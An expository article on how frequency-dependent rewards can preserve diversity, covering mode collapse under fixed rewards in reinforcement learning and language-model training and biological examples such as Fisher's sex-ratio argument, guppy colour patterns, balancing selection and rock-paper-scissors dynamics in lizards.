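# Frequency-dependent rewards as a way to keep diversity under optimisation

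## Why a fixed reward loses diversity and what frequency-dependent payoffs change

The size of a frequency-dependent reward depends on how common the rewarded option already is. Biologists in the nineteenth century described how a body colour can protect an animal while few others share it and stop protecting it once most do. Designers of evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by copying and varying the better ones, later built the same dependence into their scoring rules. So did researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. All three fields are interested in this dependence because it can preserve diversity. Selection that always favours the best option tends to eliminate the others, but a reward that falls as an option spreads can keep several in place.

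An outcome is anything a population can contain or a policy can produce, such as a body form, a strategy in a game or an answer to a question. A policy is the rule, usually a random one, that a learning program uses to choose what to do. The distribution $p$ gives the share or probability of each outcome, and these add up to one. A fixed reward is a number attached to each outcome that stays the same however common the outcome becomes.

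### The average of a fixed reward

Ordinary optimisation tries to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

If three outcomes have rewards $r = (1, 1, 0.5)$, the average reward is $J = 1 - 0.5\,p_3$, because the shares add up to one. The average depends only on the share of the third outcome, so the distributions $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ all score 1.

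The simplex is the set of all distributions, which for three outcomes is a triangle. Each corner, or vertex, is a distribution with only one outcome, and a face, such as an edge, contains all the distributions that use only certain outcomes. $J$ is linear, meaning that equal steps in one direction change it by equal amounts, so it cannot have a peak inside the triangle with lower values all around it. The distributions that maximise $J$ form a face. If one outcome is best, that face is a vertex; here it is the edge joining the first two outcomes.

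Tasks with many steps have the same geometry. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The achievable frequencies form a flat-sided solid and expected reward is linear on it, so at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. When language models are trained on problems with checkable answers, different policies can tie for the highest expected reward, because the checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that a model reaches the maximum whether it repeats one correct answer or spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

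Maximising the average of a fixed reward drives the distribution to a face of the simplex and gives no reason to stay spread out on that face. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training language models from human feedback, makes the stronger claim that reward maximisation puts all the probability on one optimal sequence. That follows from the objective only if a single sequence is strictly best. Many convergence proofs assume a single best outcome. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), like earlier work, assumes that all mean rewards are distinct, which rules out ties. With ties, the objective removes the worse outcomes but doesn't determine how probability is divided among the tied ones, which depends on the learning rule.

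### Selection towards the face

The simplest such rule comes from evolutionary game theory, which treats the payoff from a game as reproductive success. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out its central formula, the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $f_i$ is the payoff to outcome $i$ and $\bar f$ is the population's average payoff. An outcome's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The equation describes organisms that reproduce in proportion to their fitness, as well as people who imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

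When payoffs are fixed, so that $f_i = r_i$, the equation has an exact solution in which each initial share is multiplied by $e^{r_i t}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the example starts at $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, the ratio of the third outcome to the first decays as $e^{-0.5t}$, while the ratio of the first to the second stays at 3 to 2. The population therefore converges to $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, losing the worse outcome and keeping both good ones in their original proportions.

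This first loss can do harm on its own, because an outcome that scores badly in training may be the useful one elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that answered as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carried label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then trained the model on label A alone, rewarding correct answers. Alice's probability went to 1 and Bob's to 0. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were identical under both labels.

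### How the likelier of two equal outcomes gains

Most reinforcement learning does not follow the replicator equation. A typical policy stores an adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit, for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Policy gradient training moves each logit in the direction that raises $J$. Differentiating gives

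$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i a_i, \qquad a_i = r_i - J$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is the reward minus the current average. The factor $p_i$ is there because the program learns about an outcome only as often as it produces it. Subtracting one logit's equation from another's gives the rule that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove for any two outcomes:

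$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1 a_1 - p_2 a_2$$

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage $a$, so the right-hand side becomes $(p_1 - p_2)\,a$. If they share the best reward and a worse outcome still has positive probability, the average reward is below the best, so $a$ is positive and the more likely of the two gains on the other. At probabilities $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, the average is 0.75 and $a$ is 0.25, so the log-ratio of the first outcome to the second grows at a rate of 0.025, whereas it would stay constant under the replicator equation.

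Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio keeps rising but leave open whether the less likely outcome retains some share in the end. For exact gradient ascent, a short argument shows that it does not. The quantities $p_i a_i$ sum to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logits of the worse outcomes fall without limit, so the logit of some best outcome must rise without limit. Let $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the difference $v_2 - v_1$ stays constant when outcomes 1 and 2 are tied. If outcome 1 started ahead, $v_1$ goes to zero while $v_2$ approaches a positive value, so $p_1/p_2 = v_2/v_1$ grows without bound. Exact softmax training therefore ends with all the probability on the best outcome that was likeliest at the start, or shared among several if they started exactly tied for likeliest.

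The loss of diversity can be slow, however. In the example, $a$ equals half of $p_3$, so the force that separates the two good outcomes weakens as the bad one disappears. Starting from $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, the policy reaches about $(0.75, 0.22, 0.03)$ after about 55 units of time. Reaching a split of 95 to 5 takes roughly 2,400 units. A training run of ordinary length could easily end while the policy still produces both good outcomes.

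This tempers the claims of Sinha and colleagues, who call collapse inevitable under expected reward and say that the likelier outcome grows exponentially relative to the others. In their abstract, they say that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That describes the replicator equation, under which outcomes with equal rewards keep their ratio. The theorem they prove is the softmax rule above. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the exact gradient is zero and the probabilities don't change.

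The factor $p_i$ can also slow the learning of a strictly better outcome. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) use rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and start the policy at $(0.01, 0.05, 0.94)$. Both good outcomes have rewards far above the average of about 0.15, but the second is five times as likely as the first, so its logit grows more than four times as fast. In their run, the policy headed for a sub-optimal vertex and took over 7,000 iterations to escape. The worst outcome keeps the policy trapped because it lowers the average reward, which gives the second-best outcome a positive advantage it would otherwise lack.

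### Random drift among tied outcomes

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. A common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Two equally likely answers seldom appear equally often in a group, and the one that appears more often gets the larger push. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small softmax policy in which three outputs were correct and all the probabilities were visible. From a uniform start, training amplified whichever correct output happened to appear more often in the early samples, until the policy collapsed onto it. They also point out that an answer is unlikely to recover once it is rare. With 16 samples per group, an answer of probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 2 groups in 100 and gets no push in the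 others.

The research group Geodesic ran a similar toy model in which two outcomes had equal rewards and a third had a lower one. With exact gradient updates, the outcome that started ahead came to dominate. With sampled updates and a perfectly symmetrical start, separate runs ended at very different mixtures of outcomes. These mixtures varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

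Population geneticists call this kind of noise genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a finite population. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the correspondence for GRPO and finds that the typical fluctuation shrinks as one over the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group only halves it. In biology, drift can destroy diversity without selection. Suppose $i$ of $N$ individuals carry type A, everyone is equally fit, and at each step one random individual reproduces and one random individual dies. Eventually one type takes over, and Traulsen and Hauert show that it is A with probability $i/N$. A population that starts with 60% A and 40% B therefore has a 60% chance of ending up all A and a 40% chance of ending up all B. The replicator equation's prediction that tied outcomes keep their ratio holds only for a population too large for chance to matter.

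*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) extends this to language models trained with GRPO, where noise makes the policy drift among the correct solutions until it settles on one or a few. GRPO limits this drift because when every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the group's average and the reward term produces no update. The drift therefore requires some wrong answers, and it slows as they become rare. Under a simpler method that multiplies each update by the raw reward, without subtracting an average, the policy keeps drifting even when every answer is correct.

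### Payoffs that depend on the distribution

A fixed reward removes worse outcomes, but it does nothing to stop self-reinforcement or chance from reducing diversity among the tied ones. Counteracting that loss requires a frequency-dependent payoff, $f_i(p)$, which changes with the distribution $p$, in place of the fixed reward $r_i$. The replicator equation keeps the same form with this payoff. Frequency dependence is the normal case in evolutionary game theory, because how well a strategy does usually depends on what the others are playing.

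Frequency dependence is negative when an outcome's payoff falls as its share rises. It is positive when the payoff rises with the share, which makes concentration worse. Warning colours work this way, since predators learn to avoid the pattern they meet most often and a rare pattern gets little protection. Some language-model training also uses positive frequency dependence. When there is no answer key, the trainer rewards whichever answer wins a vote among the model's own samples. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates this kind of reward with votes among three samples. The model's preferences begin exactly balanced, so only sampling noise can tip it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

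Negative frequency dependence can stabilise an even split between the two tied outcomes in the running example. Suppose a crowding penalty reduces the payoff of outcome $i$ to $r_i - c\,p_i$, with $c = 0.5$. If the first two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, their payoffs are 0.7 and 0.8, so the rarer one gains probability until they are even and both receive 0.75. The third outcome would receive only 0.5 on entering, so it stays out. With $c = 2$, the payoffs are equal at $(5/12, 5/12, 1/6)$, so the third outcome persists, and the average of the original rewards drops from 1 to about 0.92. In this example, the third outcome persists only when $c$ exceeds 1. Sinha and colleagues' remedy for collapse, which divides an outcome's reward by its probability, also makes an outcome's payoff fall as it becomes more common.

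### A worked example with two outcomes

The mechanism is easiest to follow with two outcomes, A and B. Let $p$ be the share of A, with payoffs

$$f_A = 3 - 4p, \qquad f_B = 1$$

A rare A earns close to 3, three times what B earns, so it spreads. Once A is nearly universal it earns close to −1 and loses ground. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2-4p)$$

which is zero at $p = 0$, $p = 1/2$ and $p = 1$. Below one half the right-hand side is positive and A grows; above one half it is negative and A shrinks. Small departures from the even split die away as $e^{-t}$, while a tiny minority of either type grows at first as $e^{2t}$. Both vertices are unstable and the mixture is stable.

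A falling payoff is not enough for this. If $f_A = 6 - 4p$, A still earns 2 when it has taken over completely, more than B's 1, and B disappears. Both outcomes survive when each does better than the other while it is rare. The possibilities, with B always earning 1, are these:

| Payoff to A | Kind of payoff | What the replicator equation gives |
|---|---|---|
| $2$ | fixed, A better | A takes over |
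| $1$ | fixed, tied | every split stays where it is |
| $3 - 4p$ | negative frequency dependence | stable mixture at $p = 1/2$ |
| $6 - 4p$ | negative frequency dependence, too weak | A takes over |
| $4p - 1$ | positive frequency dependence | whichever starts above one half takes over |

Chance takes longer to eliminate a type from a stable mixture than from a tie between types with equal fixed rewards. A finite population will still lose one type eventually, but Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size when the replicator equation predicts coexistence.

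The learning rule also matters, because frequency-dependent payoffs keep changing as the distribution moves. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares softmax policy gradient with the replicator equation and attributes the slow adaptation of softmax policy gradient to its extra factor of $p_i$. In one test, the learner plays a coin-matching game with a useless third move, against an opponent that shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. The softmax learner's shortfall against the best single move grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, a close relative of the replicator equation, stayed constant. In the two-outcome example, softmax training has the same resting point at one half, provided it treats the payoffs at each moment as constants. But when A's share is 1%, A recovers about fifty times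 more slowly than under the replicator equation, so sampling may lose A before the reward for rarity can restore it.

This example differs from the maximisation of $J$ because selection does not maximise the average payoff. The average is $1 + 2p - 4p^2$, which peaks at 1.25 when A's share is one quarter. If a population starts with very few A's, their share rises past one quarter and settles at one half, where the average is only 1. The collapse argument depends on selection maximising a linear average, but the average here is curved. Selection could still be maximising some other number, computed from the whole distribution, that rises all the way to the even split and peaks there. Mathematicians call such a number a potential function. Does a frequency-dependent payoff defeat the collapse argument, or is selection maximising a potential function instead?

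## Sex ratios and rare colour forms

Most animals with separate sexes produce about as many sons as daughters. Biologists explain this by the payoff from producing either sex, which falls as that sex becomes common. As in the two-outcome example, selection holds the sexes at an even split, which is not the best ratio for the population. Darwin knew that the number of females limits how fast a population can reproduce, but according to *Sex allocation theory for birds and mammals* (Frank, 1990), he could not say how selection shaped the ratio. Carl Düsing framed an explanation in 1884, and in 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published the version biologists now use.

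### Fisher's argument

Every child has one father and one mother, so males as a group have as many children as females as a group. If males are rarer, that total is divided among fewer individuals, so the average male has more children than the average female.

In a population of 20 males and 80 females where each female has five young, there are 400 young, so each male fathers 20 on average. If the next generation has the same sex ratio and family size, a typical mother has one son and four daughters, who give her $20 + 4 \times 5 = 40$ grandchildren. A mother with three sons and two daughters has 70 grandchildren, one with five sons has 100, and one with five daughters has 25.

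In general, if a share $m$ of the population is male, a mother whose brood contains a share $s$ of sons has a number of grandchildren proportional to

$$W(s) = \frac{s}{m} + \frac{1-s}{1-m}$$

A son adds more to this sum than a daughter does when $m$ is below one half, and less when $m$ is above one half. When $m$ equals one half, $W$ equals 2 for every value of $s$, so no mother can gain by changing her mix of sons and daughters, and selection on the ratio stops.

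Selection here changes the frequency of the genes that set the sex ratio. Children don't inherit a parent's sex as they would a strategy. A male with 20 children has both sons and daughters, so his success doesn't directly raise the share of males. The replicator equation therefore doesn't apply to the shares of the two sexes. In a population short of males, a gene variant that makes its carriers produce more sons will spread, because its carriers have more grandchildren. Daughters also carry the variant and pass it on. The share of males rises only as the variant becomes common.

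Once the population is balanced, a mother with only sons does as well as a mother with equal numbers of sons and daughters. Half the mothers could produce only sons and the other half only daughters, or all of them could produce mixed broods, and selection would favour neither arrangement. Selection keeps the two sexes equally common, but nothing stops chance from removing some of the genes behind the ratio, just as it can remove tied outcomes under a fixed reward.

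Fisher's result is strictly about how much parents invest in each sex. If rearing a daughter takes twice the resources of rearing a son, selection settles at two sons for every daughter. Tai (2014), in *The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus*, lists seven assumptions behind the theory, including random mating in a very large population and equal inheritance from both parents.

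Both of these can fail in nature. *Why put all your eggs in one basket?* explains that selection favours strongly female-biased broods when brothers and sisters mate with each other. One son may be enough to fertilise all his sisters, and any further sons mostly compete with him. Equal inheritance fails for genes on the sex chromosomes. In species where males have an X and a Y, a father passes his X only to his daughters, so an X-linked variant gains if it makes its male carriers father mostly daughters. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* describes how such a variant can invade a population if the gain in transmission outweighs the harm to its carriers. Its spread then favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress it.

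### The cost of an even ratio to the population

The population with 20% males grows fourfold in each generation, since 80 of every 100 adults are females with five young each. With equal numbers of males and females, it would grow only 2.5-fold. After five generations, the female-biased population would be 1,024 times its original size and the balanced one about 98 times. Selection still moves the population toward the slower growth rate, because at every step mothers with extra sons have more grandchildren than their neighbours.

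The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Another case of individual selection trumping group selection* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, takes this as evidence of individual selection outweighing group selection. If fast-growing groups regularly replaced slow-growing ones, female-biased ratios should be widespread, but most animals have ratios close to 1:1. An even ratio maximises the product of the male and female shares, but that product does not measure growth or anything else that obviously benefits the population.

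### Experiments that began with a skewed ratio

The roughly even sex ratio in mammals and birds is weak evidence for Fisher's theory, because their sex chromosomes separate evenly when sperm or eggs form. About half the young would therefore be male even without selection on the ratio. A proper test needs a species with inherited differences in the ratio and a population that starts with an uneven ratio. Few species qualify, and Tai counted only four earlier tests.

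Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, studied the Atlantic silverside, a small fish whose sex depends partly on its genes and partly on the temperature at which it develops. In the wild, fish born in the colder water early in the season tend to become female. The researchers kept five populations at constant artificial temperatures for five to six years. These temperatures at first produced a large excess of one sex, but the share of the minority sex rose over the following generations until the ratio was balanced. According to Tai, this took between one and eight generations. Because the temperatures stayed constant, the ratio probably changed because selection favoured fish whose genes made them the rarer sex at that temperature.

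Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata* carry a driving X chromosome and father mostly daughters. Carvalho and colleagues (1998), in *An Experimental Demonstration of Fisher's Principle*, used this chromosome to set up populations with a large excess of females. These flies also had plenty of variation for selection to act on. Decarvalho (1993), in *Autosomal suppressors of sex-ratio in Drosophila mediopunctata*, had found at least four genes that counteract the drive, one on each major chromosome other than the sex chromosomes. As Fisher's theory predicts, gene variants that favoured the production of males accumulated. The share of males rose from 16% to 32% in 49 generations, and Carvalho and colleagues calculated that the populations would need about 330 generations to come close to balance.

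Fisher's argument explains part of this slowness, because the pressure towards balance fades as the population approaches it. The advantage of a son over a daughter is proportional to $1/m - 1/(1-m)$, which is 5.1 when 16% of the population is male, 1.7 at 32% and 0.4 at 45%. Tai suggests that the ratio also changes faster in species where a few genes have large effects on sex. Platyfish reached balance in three generations and hybrids of two other fruit-fly species in 16. But the platyfish result is a less clean test, because only female platyfish carry one of the chromosomes that determine sex. Tai thinks only the experiment by Carvalho and colleagues met all seven assumptions.

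Tai added a test on a copepod, a tiny crustacean that lives in splash pools above the high-tide line. It has no sex chromosomes, and many genes seem to influence its sex. Tai took lines from two sites that artificial selection had biased towards one sex, most of them to 12–22% or 73–77% males, and followed them for up to 17 generations. In seven of the eight combinations of site, direction of bias and breeding schedule, the ratio moved towards one half. Estimated times to come within five percentage points of one half ranged from 5 to 108 generations. In the eighth, the lines stayed male-biased. The unselected lines from San Diego also stayed mostly female-biased with no significant trend, which the theory does not easily explain. Tai notes that temperature and other conditions affect sex in this species and can work against selection on the ratio.

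The direction of change was largely consistent across the experiments, but its speed varied widely. A mechanism that takes 330 generations may explain the sex ratios of old species, but it would do little to protect a population that is losing one sex quickly.

### Rare colours in guppies

Male guppies, small fish native to Trinidad and nearby areas, have extremely varied colour patterns, and most of this variation is genetic. Unlike sex, a colour pattern passes from parent to offspring, so better survival directly increases the pattern's share of the population. In *Frequency-dependent survival in natural guppy populations*, Olendorf, Rodd and colleagues (2006) tested whether males with rare patterns survive better in the wild.

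The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Colorful, rare-patterned male guppies have survival advantage in the wild* describes an experiment in three streams. The researchers caught the fish, sorted the males at each site into two pattern types and returned them to natural pools. One pattern was rare in half the pools, and the other was rare in the rest. The common pattern outnumbered the rare one by three to one, according to Live Science. After 15 or 17 days, the researchers returned to catch the surviving adults. They carried out 34 manipulations in 19 pools over four years.

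The rare males had a survival rate of 84%, compared with 69% for the common ones, and the rare type survived at a higher rate in all three streams. If a pattern starts at 25% of the males, these survival rates would raise its share to about 29% in roughly two weeks, not counting any difference in breeding.

The result is persuasive because the researchers reversed the frequencies, and each pattern had the advantage when it was rare. If a bright pattern had survived well merely because it blended into a particular stream bed, it would have done so in both halves of the experiment. Coexistence in the two-outcome model also requires an advantage when rare, although the researchers tested for it at shares of one quarter and not at the very low shares where a pattern is in danger of disappearing.

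Larger fish, including killifish and pike cichlids, probably caused most of the deaths. Predators that hunt by sight can form a search image, a habit of looking for the type of prey they meet most often, and then overlook unusual prey. Olendorf and colleagues could not rule out the alternative that male guppies changed their behaviour when their pattern became rare or common. In a later laboratory experiment, killifish caught males with familiar patterns more efficiently, which supports the search-image explanation. Rare males may also have a mating advantage, since female guppies prefer males whose patterns are new to them.

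Olendorf and colleagues call their result "unequivocal support" for frequency-dependent survival, which is fair for survival over two weeks. Determining whether the effect is strong enough to maintain the guppies' great variety of patterns over many generations would require tracking how common each pattern is across those generations.

### How common the advantage of rarity is

*Meta-analytical evidence for frequency-dependent selection across the tree of life* (Gómez-Llano, Bassar and colleagues, 2024) combines 747 effect sizes from 101 studies, found through a systematic literature search, to assess how typical such results are. Each effect size measures, on a common scale, the strength and direction of the link between a form's frequency and its success. Negative frequency dependence was more common than positive, but the overall tendency was no longer statistically significant once the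 researchers accounted for the tendency of related species to give similar results.

The researchers found modest frequency dependence in many places when they looked at the size of the effects regardless of direction. So success often depends on how common a form is, but rarity helps in some cases and hurts in others. Negative frequency dependence was significant in laboratory experiments but not in field studies or mesocosms, which are enclosures that imitate natural conditions. It was also stronger when the researchers measured the number of offspring and when the forms competed for resources.

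The guppy experiment measured survival under predation in the field, and the average effect is weaker in studies of this kind. The experiment's own replicated design still supports its result. The effect may also exist more widely in nature even though the average is not significant, because field data are noisy and positive and negative cases can cancel out. But the presence of several forms in a wild population is not enough to assume that rarity is an advantage there.

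Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, accepts that negative frequency dependence maintains many polymorphisms (the coexistence of distinct inherited forms) but argues that biologists commonly misinterpret it. The review discusses several processes that they can confuse with it.

One is density-dependent selection, in which success depends on how many individuals there are. Suppose a pool contains 50 red fish and 150 blue ones. Swapping the two numbers changes both red's share and the number of red fish. Doubling both, to 100 red and 300 blue, changes the numbers but not the shares. If red's survival relative to blue shifts after the doubling, numbers matter too. The guppy reversal alone cannot separate the effects of share and number, because the rare pattern in a pool also has fewer fish.

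The killing-the-winner hypothesis about bacteria raises the same problem. According to this hypothesis, viruses hold back whichever strain is most abundant, because a virus spreads more easily when its host is plentiful. A strain may then die faster because its own cells are crowded, regardless of their share of the community. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number of cells of that strain constant while adding or removing cells of the others. If the strain's death rate stays the same, its share has no effect of its own.

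In a multiple niche polymorphism, different forms do best in different habitats. Suppose one snail colour survives better in woodland and another in grassland. A survey of the whole area would find both colours year after year, even if the colour favoured in each habitat survived better there at every frequency. A test for frequency dependence would place both forms in a single habitat at several starting frequencies. The guppy experiment came close to this by reversing the frequencies within each stream.

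Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, agree that the mechanism is hard to identify but think it may be ubiquitous. They too separate it from other explanations, such as selection whose direction fluctuates over time. If one form thrives in wet years and another in dry years, holding conditions constant should stop the alternation, but an advantage of rarity should remain. Their definition covers species as well as genetic variants within a species, so they can look for the mechanism in more places than a biologist who studies a single population.

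### Fixed fitness and frequency-dependent genes

Ruzicka, Zwoinska and colleagues (2026), in *A century of theories of balancing selection*, place negative frequency dependence within a wider category. Balancing selection is any natural selection that, without help from mutation or migration, keeps more than one version of a gene in a population. The versions are called alleles. In all such cases a rare allele has an advantage over a common one, so that both vertices are unstable, as in the two-outcome example. When there is a single mixed equilibrium $\hat p$ and selection is weak, many of the models reduce to the same approximate rule for the change in an allele's share over one generation:

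$$\Delta p \approx \alpha\, p(1-p)(\hat p - p)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. The two-outcome example has this form in continuous time, with $\alpha = 4$ and $\hat p = 1/2$.

Balancing selection can arise even when the fitness of each type of individual doesn't depend on frequency. Most animals carry two copies of each gene. Suppose individuals with two different alleles have a fitness of 1, those with two copies of allele 1 have 0.9, and those with two copies of allele 2 have 0.7. If allele 1 has share $p$ and mating is random, each copy of it is paired with another copy of allele 1 with probability $p$. Its average fitness is therefore $1 - 0.1p$, while that of allele 2 is $1 - 0.3(1-p)$. Each allele's average fitness falls as that allele spreads, and the two are equal at $p = 0.75$, where the alleles coexist.

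Biologists call this heterozygote advantage. It shows that the collapse argument requires the fixed reward to belong to the same thing whose share is changing. Here, pairs of alleles have fixed fitness, but selection changes the shares of single alleles, and sexual reproduction keeps breaking up the best pair and forming new pairs at random.

Ruzicka and colleagues consider balancing selection likely under negative frequency dependence but not inevitable, because the effect can be too weak, as in the earlier example in which A took over. Random drift can also easily remove an allele that selection holds at a very low frequency, and the population may end up with less genetic diversity than it would have had without selection. Negative frequency dependence maintains diversity much better among the self-incompatibility alleles of some plants. These plants reject pollen that carries an allele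 they have themselves, so pollen with a rare allele can fertilise more of the neighbouring plants. A new allele is the rarest and starts with the largest advantage, which allows many alleles to persist at one gene.

Little more than a decade ago, most biologists thought that balancing selection was of minor importance, because they had few well-documented cases and theory suggested that genetic trade-offs usually end with the loss of one allele. Genome sequencing has since uncovered hundreds of candidate genes, though these need further confirmation. Mutation alone also seems unable to supply all the variation in traits such as survival and fertility. Ruzicka and colleagues consider balancing selection's contribution to this variation unresolved.

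Their approximate rule also has exceptions, such as populations in which three types beat one another in a circle. Each type's success then depends on which of its rivals is common as well as on its own share, so its rarity alone is not enough to predict whether it will grow.

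## Rock-paper-scissors in lizards, bacteria and human preferences

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so no type beats both of the others. Biologists use the game as a model of circular competition, in which each type declines when the type that beats it becomes common. Whether this preserves all three types depends on the size of the loss from being beaten relative to the gain from winning, and on how thoroughly the population mixes.

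### One step of the game

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss costs $L$ and a tie is worth nothing. If individuals meet at random, the average payoffs to rock, paper and scissors are

$$f_R = p_S - L\,p_P, \qquad f_P = p_R - L\,p_S, \qquad f_S = p_P - L\,p_R$$

With $L = 1$ and shares of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for rock, paper and scissors, rock earns $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, paper earns $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and scissors earn $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The population's average payoff is zero because every win is an equal loss for someone else. Under the replicator equation, rock's share therefore changes at a rate of $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$, paper's at $+0.09$ and scissors' at $-0.04$. If these rates held for one unit of time, the shares would become $(0.45, 0.39, 0.16)$.

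Rock was the most common type and declined, as it would under negative frequency dependence, but scissors were the rarest type and declined even faster in proportion to their numbers. The formula for rock's payoff does not include rock's own share. At $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, rock's payoff is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, which equals the average, so rock is not yet at a disadvantage despite making up 80% of the population. Paper rises because its payoff is 0.7, and scissors fall because theirs is −0.7. Rock begins to decline only once paper outnumbers scissors.

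The check on rock is therefore indirect and delayed. A crowding penalty lowers a type's payoff as soon as the type spreads, but here rock's payoff falls only after paper has spread. By the time rock is scarce, paper is so common that scissors start to spread at its expense. This delay makes the shares of the three types cycle.

### Spiralling in, circling and spiralling out

The product of the three shares, $V = p_R\,p_P\,p_S$, measures how far the population is from losing a type. It is largest at the even mix, where it equals 1/27, and zero on every edge of the triangle. The replicator equation gives

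$$\frac{d}{dt}\log V = (1-L)(1-3Q), \qquad Q = p_R p_P + p_P p_S + p_S p_R$$

$Q$ reaches its maximum of 1/3 only at the even mix, so the factor $1 - 3Q$ is positive everywhere else. The outcome then depends on $L$, the penalty for a loss. If $L$ is below 1, the product of the shares rises and they spiral in to the even mix. If $L$ equals 1, the product stays constant and the shares move around a closed loop. Starting from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, where the product is 0.03, each share swings between about 18% and 52%. If $L$ is above 1, the product falls and the shares spiral out towards the edges.

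The outward spiral is very fast near the edges. Suppose a population with $L = 2$ is almost entirely rock, with 1% paper, and scissors have just begun to decline. Paper grows at a rate of 1 and takes over in about 4.6 units of time. Scissors shrink at a rate of 2, so they fall by a factor of about 10,000 in that time. Scissors then recover from roughly 0.01%, which takes twice as long, while rock falls even lower.

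| Cost of a loss | Close to the even mix | Successive low points near the edges |
|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.5$ | each turn cuts the distance to about 30% | 1%, then about 10% |
| $L = 1$ | the distance stays the same | 1% every time |
| $L = 2$ | each turn more than triples the distance | 1%, 0.01%, 0.000001% |

When $L$ is below 1, selection steadily raises the product. But the payoffs are not the gradient of the product, and a cycle of this kind has no potential function.

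### How a finite population loses types

At $L = 1$, the replicator equation predicts that no type ever disappears. In a finite population, however, random births and deaths move the shares from one loop to a neighbouring one, and no force brings them back. The shares drift this way until they reach an edge, where one type is lost. If $N$ individuals each reproduce about once per unit of time, the random steps change the shares by about $\sqrt{t/N}$ after time $t$. The time until a type is lost therefore grows only roughly in proportion to $N$.

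When one type disappears, another soon does too. Without scissors, no remaining type beats paper, so paper replaces rock until only paper remains. With $L = 2$ this happens quickly, because in a population of 10,000 a share of 0.01% is a single individual.

Updating the shares in steps also pushes them outwards. The step of one time unit above moved the shares from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.45, 0.39, 0.16)$ and reduced their product, which the exact equation keeps constant, from 0.030 to 0.028. Organisms with separate generations and learning programs that update in steps can overshoot in the same way.

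The stakes can differ between the three contests. If each winner gains what the loser loses, a type's share at the balance point is proportional to the stakes between the other two types. Halving the stakes between rock and scissors moves the balance of rock, paper and scissors from $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ to $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$. Rock becomes more common even though its wins are worth less, because it does less damage to scissors, and scissors limit paper, which beats rock.

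*Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* describes this effect in a model of three competing species. The least competitive species is expected to have the largest population and, when the population is finite and oscillates, to be the least likely to die out. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* reports a similar result in three engineered strains of bacteria that each produce a different toxin.

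### Side-blotched lizards

*An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) opens with the best-known natural example, the side-blotched lizards that Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour finds mates differently. According to The New York Times (2026), an orange male fights for territory and may guard up to six females, while a blue male guards one or two and helps other blue males fight orange ones. A yellow male has no territory and mates secretly with females that other males guard. Orange males take females from blue ones, blue males chase off yellow ones, and orange males struggle to keep yellow ones out of their large territories.

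Between 1991 and 1995, Sinervo and Lively mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 male lizards a year from daily sightings on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California. They estimated a male's success by counting the females that lived only in his range and adding his share of those whose ranges also overlapped with other males' ranges. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

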